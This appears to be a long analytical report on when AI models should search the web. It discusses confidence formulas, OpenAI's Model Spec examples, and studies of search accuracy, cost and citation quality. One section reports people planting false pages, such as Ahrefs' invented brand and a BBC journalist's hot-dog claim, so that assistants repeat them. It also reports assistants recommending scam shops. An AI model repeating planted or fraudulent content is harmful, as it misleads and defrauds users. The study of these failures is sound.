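The formula's weak point is p_memory, because the assistant has to estimate its own chance of being right before checking anything. Suppose it remembers an old population figure and sets p_memory at 0.95 when the true value is 0.4. The left side becomes (0.9 − 0.95) × 10 = −0.5, so the assistant answers from memory and is wrong six times out of ten. The question about lead in factory workers' blood carries the same risk. The assistant can also set p_memory too low. If it uses 0.8 for the question about the capital, the left side is 1.9 and it searches unnecessarily.

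Current assistants differ widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues gave several models the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Developers may reasonably disagree about the downsides of searching or the value of a source, and can write their instructions accordingly, but instructions seem to explain only part of these differences. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts, and giving its instructions to GPT-5.3-chat raised that model's total only from 140 to 169.

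One way to estimate p_memory is to have the model answer twice from memory and search only if the answers disagree. Ning and colleagues tried this, and the two answers agreed 65% of the time. Skipping the search in those cases saved an average of 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching, but producing the two answers used 2,210 of those tokens. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 points. At the paper's example prices, the assistant would have done better with a fixed policy.

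Even with a good estimate of p_memory, an assistant would still need to estimate p_search, which depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal states of six open models. For most of the models, the classifiers predicted whether the model needed help better than its own statements did, but they couldn't reliably predict whether a search would provide that help. Ning and colleagues also had difficulty predicting the benefit of searching. It had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across their questions, and their predictors explained less than 2% of the variation.

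## The case for deciding by kind of question

A third view is that the developer should write down in advance which kinds of question call for a search, based on how fast the fact changes, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the user asked for sources. The assistant then only has to recognise the kind, which avoids most of the work of estimating, for each question, how much a search would help.

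| Question | Could the answer have changed? | Cost of a mistake | Source requested? | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | No | Low | No | No |
| What is the population of Paraguay? | Yes | Low | No | Yes |
| How many drinks can I have tonight on OxyContin? | Slowly | Very high | No | Yes |
| What is the capital of France? Please give a link. | Hardly | Low | Yes | Yes |

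Any one of these reasons is enough. People at the company still have to weigh the benefits of searching against the drawbacks, but they do it once for each kind of question, so the model doesn't have to do it every time.

The main advantage of deciding by kind of question is that the model's confidence matters less. A rule that legal limits must always be looked up would cover the question about lead in factory workers' blood, however confident the model was.

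Written rules also make an assistant's behavior easier to predict and check. If the rule is to search for population figures, an outsider can ask about a hundred countries and count the searches. A rule to search whenever it seems worthwhile can't be checked this way, because nobody can show that a particular failure to search broke it. Written rules do cause some unnecessary searches. For example, a model released last month would have to search for a population figure even if it could give the latest one correctly from memory.

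### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed rules of this kind. Its *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and gives sample answers labelled as compliant or as violations. OpenAI argues that, although a model could in theory derive many of these specific defaults from broader principles, doing so on the fly is impractical and makes its behaviour harder to predict. The section "Express uncertainty" in the version of 27 October 2025, since replaced, has unusually concrete examples.

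OpenAI's section ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking includes "I don't know", which the formula for the search decision left out. But it gives only the order of the outcomes, and what a model should do depends on how much better one is than another. Here are two invented sets of values that both fit this ranking.

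| Outcome | Everyday question | Dangerous question |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 10 | 10 |
| Hedged and right | 8 | 8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −8 | −72 |
| Confident and wrong | −20 | −200 |

Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right. For the everyday question, a hedged answer is worth 8p − 8(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.5. A confident answer is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which is higher than the hedged answer's value when p is above about 0.86. So the model should admit ignorance below 50%, hedge between 50% and 86%, and answer confidently above that. For the dangerous question, the same calculation gives thresholds of 90% and about 98%.

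A search can move the model from one band to another. Suppose the model has a 0.4 chance of being right about an everyday question from memory and a 0.9 chance after searching. Without searching, its best option is to give no answer, which is worth 0. After searching, it can answer confidently, which is worth 10 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = 7, minus the penalty for searching.

A developer who adopts OpenAI's ranking still has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. OpenAI asks its models to consider this, and to be more cautious when an error could cause serious financial or physical harm, but it gives no numbers.

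#### The population of Paraguay

In OpenAI's first example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The compliant assistant searches and replies that it was approximately 6,972,807 on 8 January 2025, citing the website Worldometer, which uses United Nations data. The violating assistant answers that the population is currently 6,109,644, according to the 2022 census. OpenAI explains that the model's knowledge is probably out of date.

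The rule is sensible, but the example is less clear-cut than it looks. The two figures differ by about 863,000 people, or 14%, and Paraguay can't plausibly have grown that much in two or three years. Most of the gap must come from how the figures were produced, since one is a count and the other an estimate. After searching, the assistant replaced the count with the estimate and didn't mention that they differ. Giving both would have been more useful. The main fault in the recalled answer is the word "currently". A model could safely have said from memory that the 2022 census counted about 6.1 million people.

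The compliant answer is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice to round uncertain numbers. When a user asks how many species of megafauna (very large animals) died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100–150" both follow this advice, while "127" violates it. By that standard, an answer about Paraguay's population should say "about 7 million".

#### Two hashes

Another pair of examples concerns MD5, a function that turns any text into a string of 32 letters and digits. Changing one character of the text changes nearly the whole string, so a model can't guess the result from similar cases. OpenAI lets the assistant give the MD5 hash of "hello" from memory. In one compliant answer, the assistant says that a dedicated tool is the best way to compute a hash, but that it recalls this one, which appears all over the web, for instance in programming tutorials. This is provenance honesty,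 because the assistant tells the user that the answer came from memory and why memory might be reliable here. Saying only "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault.

The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer than the hash of "hello". A compliant assistant asked for it says it isn't sure and recommends the md5 command. Giving the hash of "hello" instead is a violation even with "I believe" in front, and a worse one without the hedge.

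This pair is a problem for anyone who wants to decide by kind of question. Neither hash will ever change, a mistake would do the same harm in both cases, and neither user asked for a source. The only difference is whether the model can answer correctly from memory. A developer could require a tool for every hash, which makes sense now that assistants can run code. But the same problem arises with the birthplaces of a famous singer and an obscure one, which can't be calculated.

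The general rule on factual errors in OpenAI's *Model Spec* does depend on confidence. If the assistant isn't confident enough, it should use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer, and it should leave out doubtful details that the answer doesn't need. The document's examples teach the model that some kinds of question call for a search, and for the rest the model has to judge its own confidence.

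#### Words instead of percentages

By default, OpenAI wants models to express doubt in ordinary language and to give percentages only if the user or developer asks. "I think" suits a best guess that may well be wrong. When the reason for the doubt matters, the model can say "If my information is up to date" or "If my sources are correct".

Phrases like these can be more useful than a number. A reader who sees "If my information is up to date" knows to look for something newer, while "70%" could reflect old information, a poor source or faulty arithmetic. But words are less exact. With the everyday values above, a model would hedge at both 51% and 85%, and a reader could not tell from "I think" which it was.

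### Four tests in order

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, combined rules about kinds of question with a check on what the model knows. Their system asks up to four questions about a request:

1. Does the user want a search? If so, retrieve.
2. Does the request need facts? If not, answer directly.
3. Could the facts change over time? If so, retrieve.
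4. Does the model know the answer? If so, answer from memory, and otherwise retrieve.

Small classifiers make these judgements from the model's internal state as it processes the request, so the model doesn't have to draft an answer first. This avoids much of the computation Ning and colleagues needed when they had a model answer twice before deciding.

The order of the tests matters. A request for a poem stops at the second test. The third sends a question about who is Pope to retrieval, regardless of the model's confidence. Self-knowledge determines the route only for the remaining questions, which are mostly about stable facts. Both hashes reach this last test, and the classifier separates them if it works.

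The procedure doesn't test how harmful a mistake would be. Someone who asks about drinking while taking OxyContin hasn't requested a search, and the basic danger of mixing opioids with alcohol isn't new information, so a confident model would answer from memory. A developer could fix this by adding a high-stakes test before the self-knowledge test, though someone would have to decide which subjects it covers.

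### Medicine and law

Medicine and law are the obvious candidates for such a test. OpenAI already has a special rule for them and for finance, but it mainly covers how firmly the assistant should answer. Under that rule, the assistant should give information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, and should add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gets dizzy and can't see when standing up too quickly. The compliant answer explains that this is typically orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure on standing. It mentions dehydration and certain medicines as common causes and says when to consult a doctor. OpenAI treats the answer "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. The compliant assistant doesn't search, and a search would probably add little. The physiology is well known and stable, and the main uncertainty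 is about this particular user, such as whether they are dehydrated, which they couldn't learn from a web page.

Medicine is too broad a category for a single search rule. Doses, drug interactions and treatment guidelines are better candidates, because small details matter and some of them change. In law, a search makes sense for the text of a statute or the deadline for an appeal, but less so for the meaning of "plaintiff". The right answer may also depend on information only the user has. An assistant helping a tenant who faces eviction should find out where they live before it looks up the law, or it may cite a real statute from the wrong country.

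Searching also risks exposing private details about the user's health. A wrong answer is usually the greater danger, but the assistant can reduce the privacy risk by searching for how the drug interacts with alcohol and leaving out the user's history.

AI companies can also make some rules harder to override than others. In OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the rule on professional advice has developer-level authority, so a company building a product on OpenAI's models can change it but the product's users can't. A hospital could, for example, allow firmer answers in a tool for its own doctors. The rule against factual errors has less authority, and a user can explicitly override it. "Express uncertainty" has the least, as a guideline that context alone can override. An AI company that wanted to require search for drug doses would presumably give that rule developer-level authority, so that a user in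 a hurry couldn't override it.

### Questions that fit no class

A rule about legal limits works only if the assistant recognises that a question involves a legal limit. A model could easily mistake the question about lead for a health question. Overlapping classes help because an assistant that missed the legal side might still search when a worker's health was at stake.

Many requests also call for several kinds of information. Someone planning a visit to a museum may want its history, its opening hours and a suggested route. The history is stable, the hours can change, and the route is the assistant's own suggestion. If the assistant treats the request as a single question, it must either search for everything or risk giving old hours. It would do better to decide separately for each claim, looking up the hours and writing the rest from memory. The reader would then need to know which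 parts the assistant had checked.

One of OpenAI's own examples fits poorly with its rules. A user asks who plays for the Giants, which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco or Tokyo, or a football team in New York. If the assistant knows that the user supports the San Francisco team, it lists that team's players "as of August 2023", seemingly without searching. Rosters change far more often than Paraguay's population, so the Paraguay example suggests that the assistant should have searched. OpenAI included the Giants example to show when an assistant should ask what the user means, which may explain why nobody fixed the date. But a model that learns from both examples will learn to search for things that change, and also that it can just date its answer instead.

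A date warns the reader that the list may be old, and it might be the best option for an assistant that can't search. But if the assistant can search, giving only a date leaves the user to look up the current list.

Questions with a doubtful premise are harder still. Suppose someone asks a model trained before May 2025 why Leo XIV chose that name. Francis is still Pope in the model's training data, so the user appears to be mistaken. From memory alone, the model can't distinguish a false premise from one that became true after its knowledge cutoff. The question also sounds like history, which a simple rule would leave to memory. So a rule about premises needs to have the assistant search before it corrects the user on anything that might have changed.

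According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The update also removed outdated guidance for models from before the reasoning era and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Developers can also write their own search rules. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to use its browsing tool for questions about recent news, and a user asks it to rewrite a message introducing herself to a group. The assistant should just rewrite the message. Explaining that it won't browse because the request doesn't involve recent news is a violation, since the user may not know the rule exists. Leaving out that explanation is reasonable here because a rewrite needs no source. If she had asked a factual question and the assistant didn't mention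 that it hadn't searched, she could think it had checked.

### Rules or judgement

No list of rules covers every question, and OpenAI has moved somewhat towards relying on judgement. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the *Model Spec* around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. OpenAI wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the honesty value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Telling users whether the model searched seems to fall under all three.

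The rewrite also adds guidance on context, meaning past conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context. It shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Under this guidance, a model wouldn't assume that a user who asks for links once wants them in every answer. It also couldn't leave out links a user had just requested because that user seemed to prefer short replies, since an inferred preference can't override an explicit instruction.

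The change may be smaller than the new structure suggests. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases because several considerations already settle their answers. The same complaint applies to search rules. Paraguay's population is an easy case, and a developer who wants to help a model with hard ones should include the museum visit or the question about the Pope's name.

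Anthropic leaves more for the model to decide. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes acknowledging when it is uncertain or doesn't know and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to be transparent, meaning that it shouldn't lie about itself or its reasoning. Anthropic grants that rules can be more predictable and easier to evaluate, but reserves strict ones for a few especially dangerous matters. Otherwise it prefers to cultivate judgement, which it thinks adapts better to new situations. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

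The disagreement about when to search is mainly about how far a developer can trust a model's judgement of its own knowledge. Good judgement would handle the two hashes and the museum visit better than any list. But it helps little when a model is confident about an outdated fact, as seemed to happen with the lead question. A short list of facts that always need a search would deal with many such cases, and Anthropic's approach doesn't prevent it from giving Claude one.

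Outsiders can't easily tell what rules Claude has about when to search. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation, only in the version used with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions used with search on, which would contain any such rules. This weakens one of the main advantages of written rules, since users can't predict an assistant's behaviour from instructions they haven't seen.

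### Do models follow the rules?

A rule also has to change what the model does. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures how far they fall short. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations with the help of models such as GPT-5, covering 225 specific points in the document, and researchers reviewed each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, with access to the *Model Spec* and a note on what compliance meant in that case. A response passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

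| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally did better. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was widest, at almost 30 points, in the part of the document that includes the rule against factual errors. Some of the improvement is probably because OpenAI had changed the rules since it trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking, the top scorer, was also the grader, so it may have favoured answers like its own, although Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against human judgements.

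The failure rates may be higher in practice. The test conversations are simple, everyday ones, averaging fewer than three per point, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. More importantly for the search decision, the test doesn't yet cover tool use, which they plan to add, so a model could score well and still answer the Paraguay question from memory.

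## Does searching make answers more accurate?

Searching usually makes answers more accurate, but the improvement ranges from about one percentage point to more than fifty. Much of that variation depends on how well the model could have answered from memory. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search. For questions that have an answer, the improvement was in the middle of that range.

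| Questions | From memory | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, mean of five models | 30.8% | 87.7% | 56.9 |
| Answerable questions from Xie and colleagues, mean of nine models | 55.5% | 68.8% | 13.3 |
| SearchHorizonBench, one DeepSeek model | 69.4% | 73.6% | 4.2 |
| Descriptions of 500 people, places and other things, GPT-5.5 | 85% | 86% | 1 |

The better the models did from memory, the less they gained from search. This is partly because a high starting score leaves less room to improve. But search also removed a different share of the errors, about four-fifths on SimpleQA and only a fifteenth in GPT-5.5's descriptions. A single page can state the one fact a SimpleQA question asks for, but a description contains many facts, and a search may find pages about only some of them.

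The rows differ in models, questions and search systems, so the pattern is only suggestive. GPT-3 is an exception on PopQA, where it did poorly from memory and still gained little from retrieval.

### Questions that have no answer

People also ask assistants questions that nobody can answer as asked. The right response is *abstention*, which means saying so or asking what the user meant instead of giving a definite answer. To see how search affects this, Xie and colleagues assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some are about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). The answerable questions, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to, are similar in subject and length,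 so a model can't spot the unanswerable ones by topic.

Each model answered each question twice, once from memory and once with a tool that could search an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. In a sample of 100, it agreed with a human reviewer on 84.

| Class | Right answers: memory | Right answers: search | Correct abstentions: memory | Correct abstentions: search |
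|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| All | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |

The paper describes these results as a 24.0% improvement in answers and a 12.8% decline in abstention. Both figures are relative changes. Search raised the first measure by 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5%, and lowered the second by 7.0 points, from 54.7%.

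Much of the loss comes from one very small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions when answering from memory and 27.5% with search. The other eight models fell by only 2.5 points on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. (The nine models' scores without search average 53.6%, so the overall drop may be nearer six points than seven.) Search therefore does little harm to abstention in large models. The bigger problem is that these models answered about half of the unanswerable questions, and nearly three-quarters of those with missing context, whether or not they searched.

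Search may discourage abstention because people mostly write down what they know. Many pages name the capital of Georgia, but few explain that "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state. Xie and colleagues used a language model to classify the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions, and only 13–22% indicated that the question had no answer. When all the evidence seemed to supply an answer, six models abstained correctly on 16–20% of questions. When all of it indicated that there was no answer, they abstained on 89–99%. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, since a famous unsolved problem is easy to recognise and also has many pages saying that it is unsolved.

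The loss is fairly easy to reverse. Telling the six models that they could abstain raised their correct abstentions from 50.2% to 60.2%, while right answers fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. Showing them examples of good abstention raised correct abstentions to 63.4%, with right answers at 69.6%. Adding searchable documents that said a question had no answer helped much less, perhaps because the search tool seldom ranked them highly.

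The test's answer key is also becoming outdated. It lists Qatar as the answer to "Where was the last World Cup held?", but the 2026 tournament was held in North America. A model that searched the web today would find the newer tournament and be marked wrong.

### Tokens per correct answer

Xie and colleagues also measured what each correct response costs. They convert everything into generated tokens:

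tokens per correct answer = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) ÷ number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number it reads, and s is the number of searches. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. The 0.25 reflects GPT-4o-mini's prices, at which reading a token costs a quarter as much as generating one.

Suppose a model answers ten questions from memory, reading 40 tokens and generating 100 for each, and gets six right. If a token read counts as a quarter of a token generated, each question uses 100 + 10 = 110 tokens, and the score is 1,100 ÷ 6, or about 183 tokens per right answer. With one search per question, counted as 500 tokens, the model reads 2,040 tokens each time and gets eight right. Each question then uses 100 + 510 + 500 = 1,110 tokens, and the score is 11,100 ÷ 8, or about 1,388. Searching adds 10,000 tokens for two more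 right answers, or 5,000 for each, which is far more than the average of 1,388.

In the experiment, search doubled the average cost from 382 to 765 tokens. The real increase was probably larger, because the paper counts each search as 500 tokens. It derives that figure from prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens, but at those prices a search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens.

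To find out when searching stops helping, Xie and colleagues varied how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make. Overall accuracy here is the average of the model's scores on answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Searches allowed | Overall accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.80% | 7,666 |
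| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

The first search brought most of the improvement, and accuracy was never higher than at three searches. Correct answers peaked at around seven searches, but correct abstentions kept falling, from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with up to nineteen. The small decline in accuracy at the end could be due to chance, but the rise in cost clearly isn't. Costs on this curve are several times higher than o4-mini's 1,020 in the main comparison, so the trend is more informative than the absolute values.

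Even the useful searches were expensive. The figures imply that going from no search to one took roughly 70,000 tokens per additional correct response, or about 4 cents at GPT-4o-mini's prices. Developers' own search tools cost a similar 3.5 cents per additional correct response on SimpleQA. OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini, which is built for long investigations, used 38,900 tokens per correct response.

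When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the share of answerable questions that six models got right fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, but the models used 3.6 times as many tokens per correct response. The models seem to have compensated for bad results by searching more.

Developers can't use these numbers to set a universal limit on searching. Xie and colleagues accept that extended searching can be justified in medical diagnosis if it makes an error less likely. The same reasoning raises the loss L in the formula for the search decision.

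### Forecasts

Forecasting tests search differently because no page can contain the answer yet. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models estimate the probability of 150 events on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on elections, sports and economic figures. The models forecast each event at five points between the opening and closing of betting, with and without search. They didn't see the market's price, and the search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date.

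The study scores forecasts by their squared error. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A model's skill score compares its average error with the market's:

skill = 1 − (model's average squared error ÷ market's average squared error)

A score of zero matches the market, and −0.5 means an error half as large again.

Search raised every model's overall skill, by between 0.14 and 0.59, but the effect depended on the subject. It helped all ten models in macroeconomics and sport, by an average of 0.96 and 0.39 respectively. It hurt seven models in politics and six in science and technology, though the average losses were only 0.08 and 0.03. In financial markets, it helped half the models and hurt the other half. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search, but its skill fell from −0.005 to −0.484 with it.

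The effect of search also depended on timing. Just before betting closed, search helped every model, by at least 0.73, presumably because the news had nearly settled many questions. Just after betting opened, three models did worse with search. There may be little to find that early except commentary, and a model that reads ten confident articles about an election may move too far from a sensible starting estimate.

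Lee and colleagues suggest that the public web lacks some of the information relevant to politics and finance. That is plausible, but they tested only 30 events per subject and give no confidence intervals, so one or two surprising outcomes could have caused the loss of accuracy in politics. The results for macroeconomics and sport are more convincing because they went the same way for all ten models. Even with search, every model did worse overall than the market price, which an assistant could have looked up and reported if the test had allowed it.

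### When a page contradicts memory

Search can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou asked six models more than 1,200 questions, on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and supplied documents in which they had altered the answer. The models replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did this less often when the altered answer was far from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their original answer.

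Some of this persists in newer, small models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with and without tools for searching the web, running code and reading files. With the tools, its score rose from 4.0% to 10.5% on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Its score fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions written so that web access would be of little use.

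Search worked well on one question, which asked for a castle in the home city of the band that recorded *Never Too Loud*. From memory, the model guessed the Tower of London. With search, it got three empty results, tried a better query, identified the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto, and found Casa Loma.

The failures happened in two ways. In one case, the model remembered an identifier correctly, but a search returned a wrong one, which the model then used in a calculation. In another, searches found nothing about an obscure historical fact. The model took this as evidence that it didn't know the fact and gave no answer, although it might have recalled it without tools. This second failure is easy to overlook because the search didn't return any false information.

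Qwen3-8B did better on GPQA when it reasoned before acting, but it still scored lower with direct access to tools (45.5%) than without them (50.0%). It scored highest, at 58.6%, when it planned first and passed tool requests to separate helper models. With this setup, planning cut the number of tool calls on GPQA from 72 to 5, and removing web search lowered the score only to 57.1%. Search therefore contributed very little to the improvement, most of which came from planning and delegation.

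A model can also rely too much on its memory. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a larger model that sometimes planned a search, then skipped it and gave a wrong answer from memory. In other cases, it searched for the wrong thing because it only half-remembered the facts, confusing a legal case with an unrelated one and a television series with its sequel. Żywot and colleagues found that a model with a strong prior belief may write queries to confirm it.

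Finding the right page is often harder than using it. In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a small model (1.7 billion parameters) scored 47.9% when it did its own searching and 74.7% when it received pages that a larger model had found. The gap is inflated because the pages came only from searches that had led the larger model to a right answer, but it still suggests that the small model was much better at using good evidence than at finding it.

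A model that always trusts pages will correctly name a new Pope but abandon the identifier it remembered correctly, while one that always trusts memory will keep the identifier but name the old Pope. Considering whether the fact could have changed partly solves this problem. If it could have, the model should usually trust a recent, reputable page. If it couldn't have, a disagreement is a reason to check another source before giving up the remembered answer.

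### Shops that aren't shops

Search can also return pages that are deliberately misleading because somebody profits from them, and shopping is the clearest example. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiting, asked Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini where to buy the products of 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). These sites impersonated real shops, sold suspected fakes or used abandoned addresses.

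Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi collected 6,795 answers, about 9% of which included a risky shopping site. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. So about one in twenty of all the answers recommended a risky shop.

The rate rose to 16% for questions about international delivery or a brand's regional websites. The assistants sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Well-known brands fared about twice as well as small ones, probably because they have more genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

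Podqi sells protection against this problem and wrote the questions itself, so its rates may not match what ordinary shoppers see. The overall rate also fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. Netcraft, a security company, ran a narrower test in which it asked four assistants for the login pages of large banks and retailers. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses. That share is small, but a person who types a bank password into a fake page can lose a lot.

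Answering from memory can also be unsafe. The British shoe company Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the retailer Next absorbed it. ChatGPT then recommended fraudulent copies of its website to people looking for its bags, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*. A model with older training data could have given the company's real web address, but that address no longer led to an official shop, and a scammer might one day buy it. The helpful answer was that the company no longer had its own website.

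People can also plant pages to see whether assistants will repeat them. Landymore describes a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which invented a brand called Xarumei and asked assistants about its nonexistent defects and sales figures. In the first round, two versions of ChatGPT got at least 53 of 56 questions right, while Perplexity failed about 40% and confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi. Ahrefs then planted false stories about the brand, and a fake investigation was more persuasive to the assistants than the brand's own FAQ.

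An invented brand is an unusually easy target because no accurate page exists to contradict the false one. It would be much harder to mislead an assistant about the capital of France. The danger is greatest for small companies, little-known people and new products, which are also the subjects on which a model's memory is weakest and searching seems most useful.

### False claims in the news

For news, an assistant's memory is out of date and early reports can be false. NewsGuard regularly asks assistants about false claims circulating online. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading assistants repeated these claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard links the increase to the introduction of live web search.

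But over the same year, the assistants also went from refusing 31% of the questions to refusing none, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. In 2024 they answered 69% of the questions and repeated a falsehood in 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. Answering every question at that rate would have raised the share of falsehoods from 18% to 26%. It rose to 35% in 2025, so roughly half of the rise could come from answering more often. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that searching and answering more often also made the assistants more useful and accurate on some questions, which a test made up of false claims wouldn't detect.

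Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's rate of false answers rose from zero to 46%, while Claude's was 10% and Gemini's was 17%. So an assistant can use live search without repeating whatever it finds.

Later evidence is mixed. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test chatbots with 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia, such as the claim that Ukraine had itself damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). That month, the British charity Full Fact (2026) reported asking several models about fake images and false claims before and after it published fact checks on them. Multiple models gave misinformation both times.

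Before a fact check is published, a search may find only the rumour, and a cautious model might do better to say that nobody has confirmed it. Once a correction is available, the remaining errors come from failing to find it or accept it. Tests on older claims may therefore be a poor guide to how chatbots handle breaking news. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested chatbots on claims that the American site PolitiFact had already checked, and PolitiFact was the source they cited most. Those chatbots could sometimes look up the verdict, which they couldn't do with a story that broke that morning.

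### Which questions benefit

Searching helps most with specific facts that a trustworthy page states outright and the model is unlikely to have memorized, such as an obscure person's birthplace, Paraguay's population, or last week's inflation figure. One to three searches will often be enough. For a famous fact that can't have changed, a search provides a link but improves accuracy very little. The same is probably true of science problems that depend on reasoning, where an irrelevant page can also make the answer worse.

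Searching is also the wrong response when the question is ambiguous. An assistant can't find out by reading about Georgia whether the user meant the country or the US state, so it should ask.

The hardest cases are when both memory and search are unreliable, as with small brands and breaking news. An assistant usually still has to search, because its memory may be out of date or lack the answer, but the first plausible result isn't enough. Before it sends someone to a shop's web address, it could check that the brand's established accounts link there. If it can't confirm that, it should say so and leave the link out.

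## Do the cited pages support the answer?

A link may lead to an error page, a page about something else, or a relevant page that doesn't contain the claim or makes the same mistake as the assistant. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a page can support a claim and still be a poor source for the person asking, for instance because it is old or describes a different group of patients.

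Researchers have audited AI products for all of these failures and report failure rates from 11% to 94%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted.

### Four answer engines in 2023

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four answer engines. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid annotators compared each sentence of the answers with the pages it cited and rated how useful each answer seemed.

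| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
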